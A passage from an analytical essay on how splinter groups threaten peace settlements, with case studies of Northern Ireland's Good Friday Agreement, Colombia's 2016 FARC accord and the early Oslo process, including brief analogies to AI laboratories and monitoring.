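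An impending split could also lead leaders to negotiate. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, moderate leaders get better terms while they still control their movement, so they have reason to seek a deal when that control starts to slip. He suggests that governments may help extremist challengers so that the moderates settle sooner. A movement that was already dividing would then negotiate and split soon afterwards, even if the talks didn't contribute to the split.

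Lounsbery and Cook tested whether mediation leads to changes in rebel groups and whether such changes lead to mediation, and found support only for the first. This is useful evidence, but it can't rule out that a leader who expects a split opens talks before anyone has left. The high figure for unfinished negotiations is similarly ambiguous, because long talks may divide a movement, or a movement that is already divided may be unable to agree on anything to sign.

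Duursma and Fliervoet tried to reduce the problem by matching years with talks to similar years without them. The odds of a split were about 6.4 times as high during a peace process in the full sample, and about 3.3 times as high in the matched sample of 1,085 observations (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 1.3 to 8.5). So some of the original association probably came from the kinds of conflict in which people negotiate. Matching can only account for what researchers have measured, and the study has no direct measure of how divided a movement was before its leaders began talks.

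Seymour, Bakke and Cunningham, however, found that in ethnic political movements the link between mediation and fragmentation disappeared once they controlled for other factors. Talks probably cause some splits and bring forward others that would have happened anyway. A government that refused to negotiate would avoid the splits that talks cause, but it might still face a divided movement later, without having won over the moderates.

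### What a splinter takes with it

Rudloff and Findley (2016), in *The downstream effects of combatant fragmentation on civil war recurrence*, argue that splintering during a war creates potential spoilers and so affects how long the peace lasts. How dangerous each splinter group becomes depends heavily on what it can take with it when it leaves. Some barely matter, so a simple count of splits does not show how much danger they pose.

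Bueno de Mesquita uses the Real IRA, which broke from the Provisional IRA during the Northern Ireland peace process, to show how resources limit a militant splinter. The Real IRA was willing to carry out very destructive attacks, but it failed to gain the larger organisation's fundraising network or businesses, and it couldn't raise the overall death toll. In the earlier example, it would be a faction that wanted to spend 80 units but had far fewer than 69.

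Perkoski (2022), in *Divided Not Conquered*, finds that splinters whose members share a single grievance are more cohesive, have clearer objectives and survive longer. Expertise may matter more than numbers, since a few people who can build bombs or run a smuggling route could sustain a campaign that hundreds of recruits without those skills could not. A faction that leaves with weapons, skilled members and a source of money can keep fighting, whereas one that leaves without them has to acquire them while the government and its former comrades are looking for it. Staff who walked out of an AI laboratory would differ in much the same way, depending on whether they had a copy of the model.

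## Why did splinter groups fail to end the Northern Ireland peace?

Four months after the Provisional IRA's political allies backed a peace agreement, a splinter group carried out the conflict's deadliest attack inside Northern Ireland. The agreement has survived that attack and every splinter attack since.

The Troubles, as the conflict is usually known, began in the late 1960s and killed almost 3,600 people. Republicans fought to take Northern Ireland out of the United Kingdom and into a united Ireland. Unionists wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, and armed loyalist groups killed people for that cause. The Provisional IRA was the largest republican force, and Sinn Féin was its allied political party. On 10 April 1998, the British and Irish governments and most of the local parties reached the Good Friday Agreement. It kept Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom for as long as a majority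 there wished, and it created an Assembly in which unionists and Irish nationalists would share power.

### What the splinters rejected

The Continuity IRA grew out of a split that predated the peace talks. Lynch (2002), in *Implementing Peace Settlements*, dates the split to 1986, when Sinn Féin dropped its refusal to sit in the Irish parliament. Traditional republicans considered that parliament illegitimate because it had accepted the partition of the island. Some of them walked out, and the Continuity IRA emerged from their side, though it did not begin attacks until the mid-1990s.

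The Real IRA rejected the ceasefire itself. The Provisional IRA had stopped fighting in 1994, resumed in 1996 and stopped again in July 1997. That September Sinn Féin committed itself to exclusively peaceful means. Michael McKevitt, the quartermaster in charge of the Provisionals' weapons, expected the peace process to end in a settlement that left partition in place, and he led a group out that autumn to form the Real IRA.

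The New IRA formed in 2012, when the Real IRA merged with a Derry vigilante group and some smaller armed factions. By then Sinn Féin was helping to govern Northern Ireland and supported its police. The New IRA rejected both and held that force against British rule was still legitimate. Dissident republicans founded a party, Saoradh, in 2016. It denies directing or supporting violence, but critics think it gives the New IRA political cover, according to *The IRA are back* (O'Doherty, 2026).

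Each splinter group objected to a different step away from armed struggle. The Provisional leaders took these steps over more than twenty years, so they never faced all the objectors at once. Moving slowly had drawbacks, as the later dispute over weapons showed, but it helped them keep most of the movement's members, money and arms.

### Excluding a party and letting it return

A dispute over whether paramilitary groups should disarm first was holding up the talks. The *Mitchell Report* (1996), by the International Body, a panel led by the former US senator George Mitchell, proposed that parties instead commit to six principles. They would use only peaceful means and accept total disarmament, verified by an independent commission. They would renounce force, oppose its use by others, and use only peaceful methods to try to change any agreement they disliked. They would also work to stop "punishment"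 attacks, in which paramilitaries beat or shot people in their own areas.

The rules of the talks allowed the two governments to exclude a party that had "demonstrably dishonoured" these principles. The governments soon had to decide whose violence counted as a breach by a party. In September 1997, a day after Sinn Féin entered the talks, a bomb exploded in Markethill. The Provisional IRA denied involvement, suspicion fell on the Continuity IRA, and Sinn Féin remained in the talks.

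On 27 December 1997, prisoners from the INLA, a small republican group, shot dead Billy Wright, leader of the Loyalist Volunteer Force (LVF), a loyalist splinter group. A chronology in The Independent lists seven Catholics and one Protestant murdered over the next four weeks. On 23 January the Ulster Freedom Fighters, a cover name for the largest loyalist paramilitary group, admitted a part in the killings. The governments excluded its political ally, the Ulster Democratic Party, from the talks on 26 January. A government paper in CAIN (1998), Ulster University's archive on the conflict, records that they would consider the party's return if the Ulster Freedom Fighters kept a complete ceasefire for some weeks. The party returned on 23 February.

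Sinn Féin was out of the talks by then. The British and Irish *Governments' Statement on the Suspension of Sinn Féin from Talks* (1998) concluded that the Provisional IRA had been involved in two murders in Belfast that month. Sinn Féin replied that it had taken no part in the killings and that the IRA must answer for itself. The governments rejected this because they had always treated the two organisations as one movement. They also noted that the IRA had explicitly denied involvement after Markethill but had not done so this time. But they said they expected Sinn Féin to return on 9 March if the ceasefire held. It returned on 23 March, eighteen days before the agreement.

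The Los Angeles Times' *Sinn Fein Expelled From Talks* reported that the suspension angered both communities and that Protestant politicians dismissed it as a slap on the wrist. Their complaint is partly fair, since Sinn Féin was excluded for about a month over two murders. But a permanent exclusion would have given the IRA little reason to keep its ceasefire, and would have let any gunman close to a party end that party's role in the talks. The governments held each party responsible for its own armed ally, but not for a splinter group that had broken away.

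### Votes and prisoners

On 22 May 1998, 71 per cent of voters in Northern Ireland backed the agreement, on a turnout of 81 per cent. In the Republic of Ireland, 94 per cent backed the accompanying constitutional change, on a turnout of 56 per cent. These votes weakened the republican splinter groups' claim to a right to fight. Militant republicans traced that right to the 1918 election, the last time the whole island had voted together, and a later vote of the whole island had now gone against them. Support was much weaker among unionists. Exit polls suggested that only a little over half of Protestants had voted yes, which left the agreement vulnerable on that side.

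The agreement also promised early release to paramilitary prisoners, but only if their organisation kept a complete and unequivocal ceasefire. Releases began in September 1998, and more than 400 prisoners had left by the end of July 2000. They were released on licence, so the authorities could send them back to prison if they returned to violence. For many victims' families this was the most painful part of the settlement, but it gave people with great standing in the armed groups a personal interest in the ceasefires. The LVF, which opposed the agreement, declared a ceasefire in May 1998 and its prisoners later qualified for release, while prisoners from the Real IRA and Continuity IRA did not qualify.

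### The Omagh bombing

On Saturday 15 August 1998, a car bomb exploded in the main shopping street of Omagh, a mixed Catholic and Protestant town in County Tyrone. Telephone warnings about half an hour earlier had indicated the courthouse, at the other end of the street, so police cleared that area and unknowingly moved people towards the bomb. It killed 29 people, including a woman pregnant with twins, and injured more than 200. The dead included Catholics, Protestants, two toddlers, three boys from the Republic of Ireland and two visitors from Spain.

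The Real IRA admitted responsibility three days later. It said it had not meant to kill civilians, and it suspended its attacks. In September it announced a ceasefire, which lasted until 2000. The INLA declared a ceasefire on 22 August. No criminal court has convicted anyone of the murders. A civil court found McKevitt and three other men liable in 2009. Two of them won a retrial but lost again in 2013.

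Gerry Adams, the president of Sinn Féin, condemned the Omagh bombing without qualification, which his party had long avoided doing after republican attacks. A week after the bombing, tens of thousands of people gathered in Omagh to mourn the dead. On 1 September Adams said that violence must be a thing of the past, and on 10 September he had his first one-to-one meeting with David Trimble, the unionist leader who was to head the new government.

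Both governments recalled their parliaments and passed emergency laws in early September. The Irish law created an offence of directing an unlawful organisation, and in 2003 McKevitt became the first person convicted of it. The measures were severe, but they targeted members of particular groups and did not bring the Real IRA a surge of recruits. The IRA had gained many recruits after 1971, when the authorities responded to violence by imprisoning hundreds of people without trial, nearly all of them Catholics.

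### Why Omagh did not destroy trust

In the trust model, a successful attack makes the other side doubt the moderates, especially when the moderates look strong. The Provisional leadership looked very strong in 1998, so on a simple reading, the Omagh bombing should have persuaded unionists that Sinn Féin had allowed it, and the agreement should have collapsed.

The bombers, though, had already left the movement and were trying to discredit its leaders. Adams could restrain the Provisional IRA but had far less control over the Real IRA. Suppose the bombing had a 70 per cent chance of success if he was sincere and an 80 per cent chance if he was not. A government that was 70 per cent confident in his sincerity before the bombing would be 67 per cent confident afterwards, compared with 37 per cent in the earlier example of strong moderates. These figures are invented, but they show why a public,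 bitter split can protect the leaders who stay.

Sinn Féin's condemnation probably mattered more than the model implies. Many of the party's supporters had defended bombings much like this one for decades, so condemning it without qualification invited charges of hypocrisy from its own side. The choice of target also hurt the Real IRA. A bomb that killed Catholics and Protestants together was hard to present as an attack by one community on the other, and it gave politicians from both communities a reason to appear together.

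The bombing discredited armed republican opposition to the agreement among the people whose support the splinter groups most needed. This doesn't prove that trust rose, as many unionists had little faith in Sinn Féin both before and after the bombing.

### Weapons and the suspended Assembly

The Provisional IRA's weapons were a greater danger to the agreement than the splinter groups were, even though the IRA's allies had accepted it. The agreement asked the parties to use their influence to achieve disarmament within two years, but it set no penalty for failure. The power-sharing government began work in December 1999, and Britain suspended it in February 2000 because the IRA had not begun to disarm. It resumed in May. Trimble resigned over the same issue in July 2001, and the IRA put its first weapons out of use that October. A year later Britain suspended the institutions again after police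 alleged that republicans had been spying inside the government buildings. They did not return until May 2007.

The trust model explains the delay in disarming much better than it explains Omagh. Nobody doubted that the Provisional leaders could dispose of their own arms, so unionists read the delay as unwillingness. They may have been right, but republicans may also have been right to fear that disarming quickly would look like surrender and drive more members to the splinter groups.

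In September 2005, the international commission verifying disarmament, led by the Canadian general John de Chastelain, reported that the IRA had put its arsenal beyond use. Two clergymen had witnessed the disposal. The commission published no photographs, although the Democratic Unionist Party, by then the largest unionist party, had demanded them during failed talks in 2004. According to 4ni's *Last Decommissioning Report Published* (2011), even the commission's last report omitted an inventory, and Northern Ireland's First Minister criticised the omission. Secrecy made it easier for the IRA to disarm, but it meant unionists had to take the witnesses' word that it had done so.

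The main loyalist groups disarmed later still, between June 2009 and February 2010, and loyalists killed more people than the attention paid to republicans suggests. In July 1998, during protests over a banned Protestant march, loyalists set fire to a house in Ballymoney and killed three young brothers. A feud between the LVF and the group it had split from killed five people in 2004 and 2005. The Independent Monitoring Commission (2011) found that, counting shootings and assaults together, loyalists caused more casualties than republicans until 2010. Much of this violence hurt people in loyalists' own communities, which may be why it did less damage to relations between the signatories.

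### Naming who was responsible

Britain and Ireland set up the Independent Monitoring Commission in January 2004 in response to the collapse of 2002. Its four commissioners were a former Northern Ireland politician, a former Irish civil servant, a former British police officer and a former deputy director of the CIA. Every six months it reported on all the paramilitary groups, and the governments could not delay the reports and had to publish them. The commission cost about £6.2 million over seven years, a small sum for monitoring that a settlement with an AI might also need.

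The Independent Monitoring Commission was useful because it distinguished what an organisation had done from what individual members or splinters had done. After a gang stole more than £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast in December 2004, the commission attributed the robbery to the Provisional IRA, which denied it. Because the commission had blamed the IRA then, unionists found it harder to dismiss as wishful thinking its later findings that the IRA was giving up paramilitary activity.

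In the commission's first year, paramilitaries injured or killed about four people a week. By its last six-monthly survey, the rate had fallen to about a third of that. The commission recorded 21 murders over its lifetime, four of them by dissident republicans in 2009 and 2010. It's impossible to tell from these figures how much the commission contributed to the decline, because the IRA disarmed and power-sharing returned over the same years. The Irish Times' *International Monitoring Commission found IRA ‘out of business’* reports the commission's conclusion that the IRA had ceased to be a paramilitary group, but also a later police view that some of the organisation's structure still existed.

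### Former republicans and the police

In January 2007 Sinn Féin accepted the police service, and splinter groups tested that decision in March 2009. The Real IRA killed two soldiers at a barracks in Antrim on 7 March, and the Continuity IRA killed a police officer, Stephen Carroll, two days later. Martin McGuinness, a former IRA commander who was by then deputy First Minister, stood beside the chief constable and called the killers traitors to Ireland. When a bomb killed another officer, Ronan Kerr, in Omagh in April 2011, McGuinness condemned that killing too.

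This resembles in-group policing, except that republicans left the punishment to a police force they shared with their old opponents. The alternative was for republicans to punish spoilers themselves, which was worse. When gunmen killed a Real IRA member in Belfast in October 2000, many people blamed the Provisional IRA, which denied it. If the Provisional IRA was responsible, it restrained a spoiler by breaking the principles its own party had signed.

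The splinters also operated across the border, so neither state could suppress them alone. The two governments signed an agreement on police cooperation in 2002, and their police forces were still working together against dissidents in 2026.

### The attacks of 2026

On the night of 30 March, two masked men hijacked a food delivery driver in Lurgan, put a bomb in his car and ordered him to drive it to the police station or be killed. The Northern Ireland police statement *ACC Ryan Henderson speaks to media* (PSNI, 2026) called the device crude but viable. Officers evacuated about 100 homes, and army specialists made the bomb safe. The New IRA claimed the attack (Euronews, 2026), and in May police charged a 48-year-old man with attempted murder.

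Attackers used the same method at Dunmurry, on the edge of Belfast, on 25 April. This time the bomb exploded while police were moving residents away, but it injured nobody. Police described the attack as an attempt to undermine the 1998 agreement, according to Associated Press' *Car bomb explodes outside Northern Ireland police station* (2026). Morning Star's *Stormont and PSNI condemn suspected New IRA attack on police station* (2026) reports that Michelle O'Neill, the Sinn Féin First Minister, joined the chief constable in condemning it.

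Irish police found a more serious device in July, when they stopped a car near Carrickmacross, close to the border. They arrested the driver on Wednesday 22 July, according to Associated Press' *Irish police intercept car bomb near Northern Ireland border* (2026). O'Doherty reports that the car was heading to Derry and that police said the bomb was military grade and contained the plastic explosive Semtex. O'Keeffe's *Gardaí suspect New IRA planned to move military-grade explosives across border* (2026) describes the interception as a joint cross-border operation.

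Irish police seized explosive material and bomb components in County Louth on 23 October and arrested two men, according to Anglo Celt's *Explosive material and components seized in Louth* (2026). They later charged an uncle and nephew. Four days after the seizure, someone posted a viable bomb to a hotel in Derry, and police considered dissident republicans one possibility. A letter bomb addressed to a police officer in the city followed, according to The Irish Times' *Letter bomb sent to Derry police officer draws condemnation* (2026).

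### Competing explanations

One explanation is that people were tired of war. That helps explain the 1994 ceasefires, which came before the agreement, and the revulsion after Omagh. It explains less well why this settlement lasted when an earlier one did not. The conflict had already killed around a thousand people by 1974, yet a power-sharing government formed that January fell within five months.

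The 1974 settlement, like the 1998 agreement, shared power between unionists and nationalists and gave the Republic of Ireland a role. But it left out the armed groups' political allies and never went to a referendum, and a loyalist strike with wide unionist backing brought it down. The 1998 agreement included the parties close to the main armed groups and gave their prisoners and politicians something to lose. This fits Lynch's argument that a settlement's fate depends on struggles between factions within each party, and on whether carrying it out helps the factions that want it. However, the 1998 agreement left disarmament vague, and its rules let either main bloc bring down the government. The Assembly stopped working again from 2017 to 2020, after the two largest parties fell out, and from 2022 to 2024, when the Democratic Unionist Party boycotted it to protest the post-Brexit trade rules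 that Britain and the European Union had agreed for Northern Ireland.

Infiltration clearly weakened the splinters. An American informer for the FBI and MI5 gave the main evidence against McKevitt, and The Independent reported in 2021 that a joint MI5 and police operation in 2020 was said to have dismantled the New IRA's leadership. Yet informers did not prevent Omagh, and the New IRA was planting bombs again within a few years of that operation. In The Irish Times' *Dissident republicans* (2026), experts judged that the security services had the threat under control but that significant risks remained. Good intelligence can keep a campaign small, but it doesn't explain why so few people wanted to join one.

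Lack of popular support seems the most important of the four causes, partly because it made the other three work better, though a single case can't separate them cleanly. It gave informers fewer people to watch, made condemnation safer for Sinn Féin and left the splinters without enough supporters to paralyse the government as the strikers did in 1974. The agreement's design helped to keep support low, through the referendums and by giving republicans a peaceful route to power. Rayo's *Police Chief* quotes the chief constable as saying after the Lurgan attack that the dissidents have "no support". That can't be literally true, since a group needs some people to store its explosives and drive its cars. A few dozen helpers may be enough to sustain a bombing campaign for 28 years, but it would take far more to make either community abandon the agreement.

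## Why did armed dissidents multiply after Colombia's 2016 accord?

The groups that rejected Northern Ireland's agreement stayed small. In Colombia, groups that trace their origins to the FARC, the guerrilla movement that disarmed under the 2016 accord, have thousands of fighters and control territory, even though most of the guerrillas who accepted the accord have kept to it.

The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a Marxist group, had fought the state since 1964. Under the 2016 accord, its members would disarm and form a political party with ten guaranteed seats in Congress for two terms. A new court, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, would try guerrillas and soldiers for the worst crimes, and those who told the truth could avoid prison. The government promised three million hectares for landless farmers within 12 years, help for coca growers who switched crops, and public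 services for neglected rural areas.

Voters narrowly rejected the first text in a plebiscite on 2 October 2016, by about 50,000 votes according to Gomez Suarez (2026) in *Colombia's lessons for peace*. The negotiators revised the text and, by his count, included 96 per cent of what No campaign leaders had asked for. The parties signed it on 24 November, and Congress ratified it without a second popular vote. Opponents could therefore say that politicians had overruled the public, a claim that opponents of the Good Friday Agreement could not make. Two of the three presidents elected since then have been critics of the accord.

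### Who kept to the accord

According to MercoPress' *Colombia's peace deal turns ten with 36% of its commitments fulfilled* (2026), more than 13,600 fighters handed over their weapons, and in 2017 the country had its lowest homicide rate in over three decades. The 13,600 figure probably includes part-time militia members and prisoners. González Posso (2026), in *Las cifras sin sustento no dan cuenta de la realidad actual*, estimates that the United Nations registered roughly 9,000 armed fighters, not counting those in jail.

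About 85 per cent of the more than 14,300 former FARC members accredited under the accord remain within the law, according to *A diez años del Acuerdo de Paz* (Navarro, 2026). The United Nations (2026) counted over 11,000 people still in the reintegration process in June. They have founded more than 300 cooperatives since 2017, and at least 27 won seats on local community boards in April 2026. The FARC's successor party, now called Comunes, won less than 1 per cent of the vote in 2018 and never became a serious national force, but it stayed in politics and did not return to war. Its guaranteed seats expired in July 2026.

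### Three routes into the dissident groups

Some units never disarmed. In mid-2016, before the signing, the FARC's First Front in the south-east announced that it would keep fighting under a commander known as Iván Mordisco. The FARC leadership sent a more senior commander, Gentil Duarte, to bring the unit back under its control, but he joined it. Their network grew into the Estado Mayor Central (EMC), or Central General Staff.

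Other dissidents signed the accord before taking up arms again. Iván Márquez, who had led the FARC's negotiators, announced his return to arms in August 2019 alongside several other well-known commanders. They called their group Segunda Marquetalia, after the place where the FARC began. In Stedman's terms, Márquez had been inside the agreement before he left it, unlike Mordisco, who was an outside spoiler from the start.

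Most of today's fighters probably took neither route. In late May 2026 two dissident groups fought in the department of Guaviare, and officials recovered close to 50 bodies. The United Nations presumed that most of the dead were combatants, and eleven were children. Those children were no older than eight when the parties signed the accord. Recruits that young can hardly have weighed its terms and rejected them, and the organisations they joined are new ones that use the names of older ones.

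### How talks divided them again

Colombia's official memory institute, the Centro Nacional de Memoria Histórica (2025), treats the EMC and Segunda Marquetalia as the two large dissident projects. Both broke apart after President Gustavo Petro, who took office in 2022, began Total Peace, a policy of negotiating with many armed groups at once.

The EMC was a loose federation, and its commanders disagreed about how much to concede. In March 2024 the government suspended its ceasefire with the EMC in three south-western departments after fighters attacked an Indigenous community. Mordisco's faction left the talks, while a faction under a commander known as Calarcá stayed and became the Estado Mayor de Bloques y Frentes (EMBF). That July the government ended its ceasefire with Mordisco's faction, the larger of the two, according to the International Crisis Group. The fighting in Guaviare two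 years later was between these two factions.

Segunda Marquetalia entered talks in June 2024. By the end of the year, the commander Walter Mendoza was leading a new alliance, the Coordinadora Nacional Ejército Bolivariano (CNEB), and negotiating without Márquez.

Both splits happened before talks had finished, the stage at which Duursma and Fliervoet found the highest risk of splitting. The factions that broke away were willing to negotiate with the government but were weaker than the groups they had left. *Estado Mayor de Bloques y Frentes (EMBF)*, a profile by the European Union's asylum agency, mentions an attack that supposedly did not reflect the group's policy, which raised doubts about whether its leaders could control their members.

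### Counting the fighters

MercoPress reports that the Colombian armed forces estimate illegal armed groups have about 29,000 members, up from about 13,000 in 2022. *27.000 combatientes y récord en disputas* (Cajiao, Arias and Tobo, 2026), published by the research organisation Fundación Ideas para la Paz, breaks down the official count in more detail. It gives 27,121 members in December 2025, 23.5 per cent more than a year earlier. Of these, 13,794 carried weapons and the rest belonged to support networks.

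Both totals include groups that are not dissidents, namely the National Liberation Army (ELN), an older guerrilla movement that never joined the accord, and the Clan del Golfo, a trafficking organisation with roots in right-wing paramilitary groups. The Clan del Golfo grew by 30 per cent in 2025, or almost 2,300 people, which implies about 10,000 members. The Rio Times' *Colombia Peace Process 2026* (2026) puts the EMC alone at 3,200 to 4,000 fighters.

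González Posso, who heads the Colombian peace institute Indepaz, distrusts the official figures. Nobody has published a definition of "support network" or a margin of error, and he suspects that analysts apply assumed growth rates to unreliable baselines. Some of the growth also comes from reclassification, since adding one group to the list accounted for 620 of the 5,000 new members in 2025. He also notes that former FARC commanders put their old movement at 40,000 to 60,000 people, including unarmed members, so comparing the official figures with the FARC's armed strength alone is misleading.

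The exact membership counts are not very reliable, but the increase is probably real, because measures that don't depend on counting members also rose. Cajiao and colleagues recorded 115 clashes between armed groups in 2025, up from 86, and an 85 per cent rise in victims of forced displacement.

On these figures, defectors from the accord can't account for most of the growth. Even if 15 per cent of the 14,300 accredited members had rearmed, they would number about 2,100, or 8 per cent of the total at the end of 2025. The true share should be lower, since some of that 15 per cent are dead. FARC militia members who never registered could raise the share, but nobody knows how many there were.

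### Territory and money

The FARC taxed coca and gold, settled local disputes and kept rivals out of the areas it controlled. When its fighters left in 2017, the state did not take over those functions. The ELN, the dissidents and the Clan del Golfo now fight over the cocaine routes, mines and border crossings. An agreement that disarms only one armed group leaves what that group controlled to whoever arrives first. Similarly, if one laboratory gave up AI capacity, its rivals might take it up.

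Geography and timing both support this explanation. The United Nations finds the worst violence where armed groups compete for territory and illegal income and the state has little presence. Cajiao and colleagues date the growth from 2018, soon after the FARC left. They counted 13 disputed zones at the start of 2026, almost twice as many as in 2022.

Illegal income made the territory the FARC had left worth fighting over. The EMC depends heavily on drug trafficking, illegal mining and extortion, according to the conflict database UCDP. Cajiao and colleagues report that armed groups now attract recruits with salaries, bonuses and holidays, which suggests that ideology isn't the main draw. But drug money can't by itself explain why the groups multiplied, because the FARC relied on cocaine for decades while remaining one disciplined organisation. Drug money contributed to the split once no single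 group was strong enough to monopolise it. Some dissidents could also retreat to Venezuela. EUAA's *FARC dissidents* describes bases there, including Segunda Marquetalia's in the border state of Apure.

### Slow implementation

The accord contains more than 550 commitments and gives the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame a formal role in checking whether the parties carry them out. The institute's counts, as percentages of all commitments, show that implementation started slowly and then progressed very little.

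| Date | Complete | Intermediate | Minimal | Not begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 25 | 15 | 36 | 24 |
| November 2021 | 30 | 19 | 37 | 15 |
| November 2023 | 32 | 19 | 39 | 10 |

By the tenth anniversary the completed share had reached 36 per cent, with five years of the 15-year schedule left. Rural reform, the part most likely to have filled the vacuum, was still among the least implemented in 2023, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Kroc Institute releases eighth report on Colombian peace agreement implementation*. By June 2026 the government had delivered almost 370,000 of the promised three million hectares, only 114,000 of them with final titles. Colombia's Comptroller estimates that delivering all three million would take about 400 years at the current pace. At the average pace since 2016 it would take closer to 80 years, still far longer than the 12-year target.

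The Kroc Institute compared peace accords in different countries and found that dissident groups were more likely to emerge where implementation was weak (University of Notre Dame, *Kroc Institute identifies Colombia's next steps in fourth peace implementation report*). Santos, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for Colombia's 2016 accord, also blames many of the country's problems on the failure to implement it.

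Slow reform may explain less of the growth in armed dissidents than supporters of this explanation claim. Armed groups obstruct land titling and road building, so some of the delay results from the violence. Mordisco rejected the accord before there was anything to implement. Rural poverty, on a measure that includes schooling and housing as well as income, fell from 38.6 to 22.4 per cent between 2018 and 2025, while the armed groups grew. Faster reform would probably have helped most where it brought police, judges and land titles into former FARC areas before other groups arrived, but after 2018 it was already late for that.

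### Killings and legal insecurity

The Ombudsman's Office counts 521 signatories killed in ten years, and the United Nations had counted 493 by June 2026. Either figure is more than 3 per cent of those who disarmed. Prosecutors had obtained 109 convictions for attacks on former combatants, but only five were of people who had ordered or instigated the attacks. Armed groups also extort money from former fighters' businesses and threaten the fighters to make them rejoin.

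This is a severe case of Fearon's commitment problem, because the FARC gave up its means of defence in exchange for protection that the state could not reliably provide. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Preventing Renewed Conflict in Colombia* warns that a sustained rise in killings could cause former fighters to abandon reintegration in large numbers. So far they haven't, so the killings are a poor explanation for the growth in the number of fighters. The killings may have done more to discourage members of other groups from disarming.

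Legal insecurity mattered most to leaders. Jesús Santrich, who rearmed with Márquez, had been arrested in 2018 after the United States accused him of conspiring to export cocaine. The accord protected former guerrillas from extradition only for conduct before they signed. Márquez's group said that the state had betrayed them. Critics said that Santrich had kept trafficking and was fleeing prosecution. On either account, fear of prosecution helps explain why a handful of commanders left, bringing experience and a famous name to the dissidents. It does little to explain why a teenager would join the EMC for a salary in 2025.

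González Posso argues that none of these causes explains the violence alone, and that resistance to reform by people with economic and political power is also a cause. That is fair, but uncontrolled territory with valuable illegal trade explains the most, because it accounts for where the groups grew and why the Clan del Golfo and the ELN also grew, though neither had a grievance about how the accord treated the FARC.

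### Spoilers or criminal businesses?

If groups that never belonged to the FARC grew for the same reasons as the dissidents, the dissidents may not be spoilers. A group fighting for a gold mine may not care whether the accord survives. González Posso describes the post-FARC groups as parts of "macrocriminal complexes", alliances in which traffickers, armed groups, businesspeople and corrupt officials profit from violence. He thinks they can do great local harm but have no prospect of taking national power.

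Under Total Peace, the Colombian government drew a similar distinction. It held peace talks with groups it regarded as political, and separate "socio-legal" conversations about surrender to the courts with groups it regarded as criminal. This gave traffickers a reason to look political. González Posso thinks Calarcá's group is trying to preserve a political identity, though its illegal businesses constrain it.

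Stedman's definition of a spoiler depends on motive, so it probably fits Mordisco in 2016 and Márquez in 2019 better than it fits most of their successors. The successors' violence can still undermine the accord, because killing a former guerrilla over an unpaid extortion demand makes disarming look just as dangerous as killing him to punish a traitor. But the remedies differ, because better political terms offer little to someone fighting for a smuggling route.

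### Total Peace and the case for negotiating

Petro's government talked to dissident factions, the ELN, the Clan del Golfo and urban gangs. The best evidence in favour of these talks comes from Indepaz's *Las cifras contra la guerra y la Pax Romana* (2026), which shows that recorded abuses of civilians fell during the ceasefire with Calarcá's group from April 2024 to June 2025. The fall was in the kinds of abuse that the ceasefire prohibited, which did not include extortion. In June 2026, 99 members of the CNEB disarmed in the southern department of Putumayo.

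Those are modest results for nearly four years of talks, and the armed groups roughly doubled their membership during that time. A ceasefire with the state left each group free to fight its rivals, and expanding before a settlement could give it more bargaining power. However, the National Security Policy Center (2026) concludes that Petro's Total Peace policy failed to stop an expansion that was already under way.

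### The end of the talks and the case for force

Abelardo de la Espriella won the presidency in June 2026 with 49.6 per cent of the vote to his opponent's 48.7, promising to end Total Peace. In late August he signed resolutions closing the talks with Calarcá's group, the CNEB and a paramilitary group (Europa Press, *De la Espriella pone fin oficialmente a los procesos de diálogo*, 2026). The resolution on Calarcá's group cited broken agreements and a lack of real will for peace. On 11 September he ended all remaining talks and told the groups to submit to justice or face the full force of the state (Dorado Suaza, *Colombia's de la Espriella ends negotiations with armed groups*, 2026).

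He has also cut the budget of the Special Jurisdiction for Peace and called the 2016 accord a "mess". On 30 October the UN Security Council renewed its mission in Colombia but limited it to reintegration and security guarantees, according to Xinhua's *Security Council renews mandate of UN Verification Mission in Colombia* (2026). The mission will no longer monitor rural reform, a change that MercoPress says the government requested.

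Late on 23 November, the eve of the accord's tenth anniversary, a car bomb exploded outside the regional government's offices in Villavicencio. It injured 25 people and damaged more than 80 buildings, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Presidente da Colômbia acusa dissidentes das Farc de atentado que devastou cidade* (2026). President De la Espriella blamed dissidents linked to Ómar Pardo Galeano, known as Antonio Medina. Pardo had signed the accord but later rearmed, and the Special Jurisdiction for Peace expelled him in 2023, according to La Nación's *¿Por qué se intensificó la violencia en Colombia?* (2026). Two days after the bombing, no group had claimed it and the investigation was still open. The date suggests that the bombers were targeting the accord, but they could as easily have been responding to the government's offensives.

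Supporters of force can point out that the FARC negotiated seriously only after years of military pressure had killed several of its leaders and greatly reduced its ranks. They can also argue that repeated offers of talks reward groups for arming. But Cajiao and colleagues found that security-force operations rose by 34 per cent in 2025 without significantly weakening the armed groups. Bombing is less effective against many small, mobile groups than it was against the FARC's large camps, and it risks killing children the groups have recruited.

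Force and negotiation worked together against the FARC because its leaders could get most of their fighters to disarm and came to believe the government would keep its word. Neither condition holds now. The 99 CNEB members who disarmed in June asked the incoming president to honour their agreement, but he closed the zone where they were living. Armando Novoa, who had negotiated for the previous government, warned that some of them could take up arms again. Even if they don't, the next commander who considers disarming will know that a new president can cancel the terms.

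## How did attacks by opponents damage Israeli-Palestinian agreements?

The FARC handed over its weapons within a year of signing Colombia's accord. Israel and the PLO chose a much slower process in the 1990s, in which they had to negotiate a new withdrawal or agreement every few months, and opponents on both sides attacked it throughout.

Secret talks in Norway produced the first Oslo accord, which Yitzhak Rabin's government and Arafat's PLO signed in September 1993. The two sides recognised each other, and Israel agreed to withdraw from the Gaza Strip and the West Bank city of Jericho. Palestinians would govern parts of the occupied territories for a five-year interim period. The PLO renounced terrorism and repeatedly promised to control Hamas and similar groups, a promise that *Making Peace with the PLO* calls a key factor in Israel's decision to sign. The parties left Jerusalem, borders,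 refugees and Israeli settlements for later talks. The Cairo agreement of May 1994 set up the Palestinian Authority in Gaza and Jericho, and an agreement in September 1995 extended the Authority's rule to more West Bank cities.

### Attacks the process survived

Hamas began bombing three weeks after the first accord. Its four bombs that autumn killed three Israelis and did not delay the talks.

An Israeli carried out a much deadlier attack on 25 February 1994. Baruch Goldstein, a settler from New York, opened fire on Muslims praying at the Tomb of the Patriarchs in Hebron and killed 29 people before a mob killed him, according to Fox News' *Major Attacks Since 1993 Oslo Accords*. The PLO suspended talks for about a month, then returned and signed the Cairo agreement.

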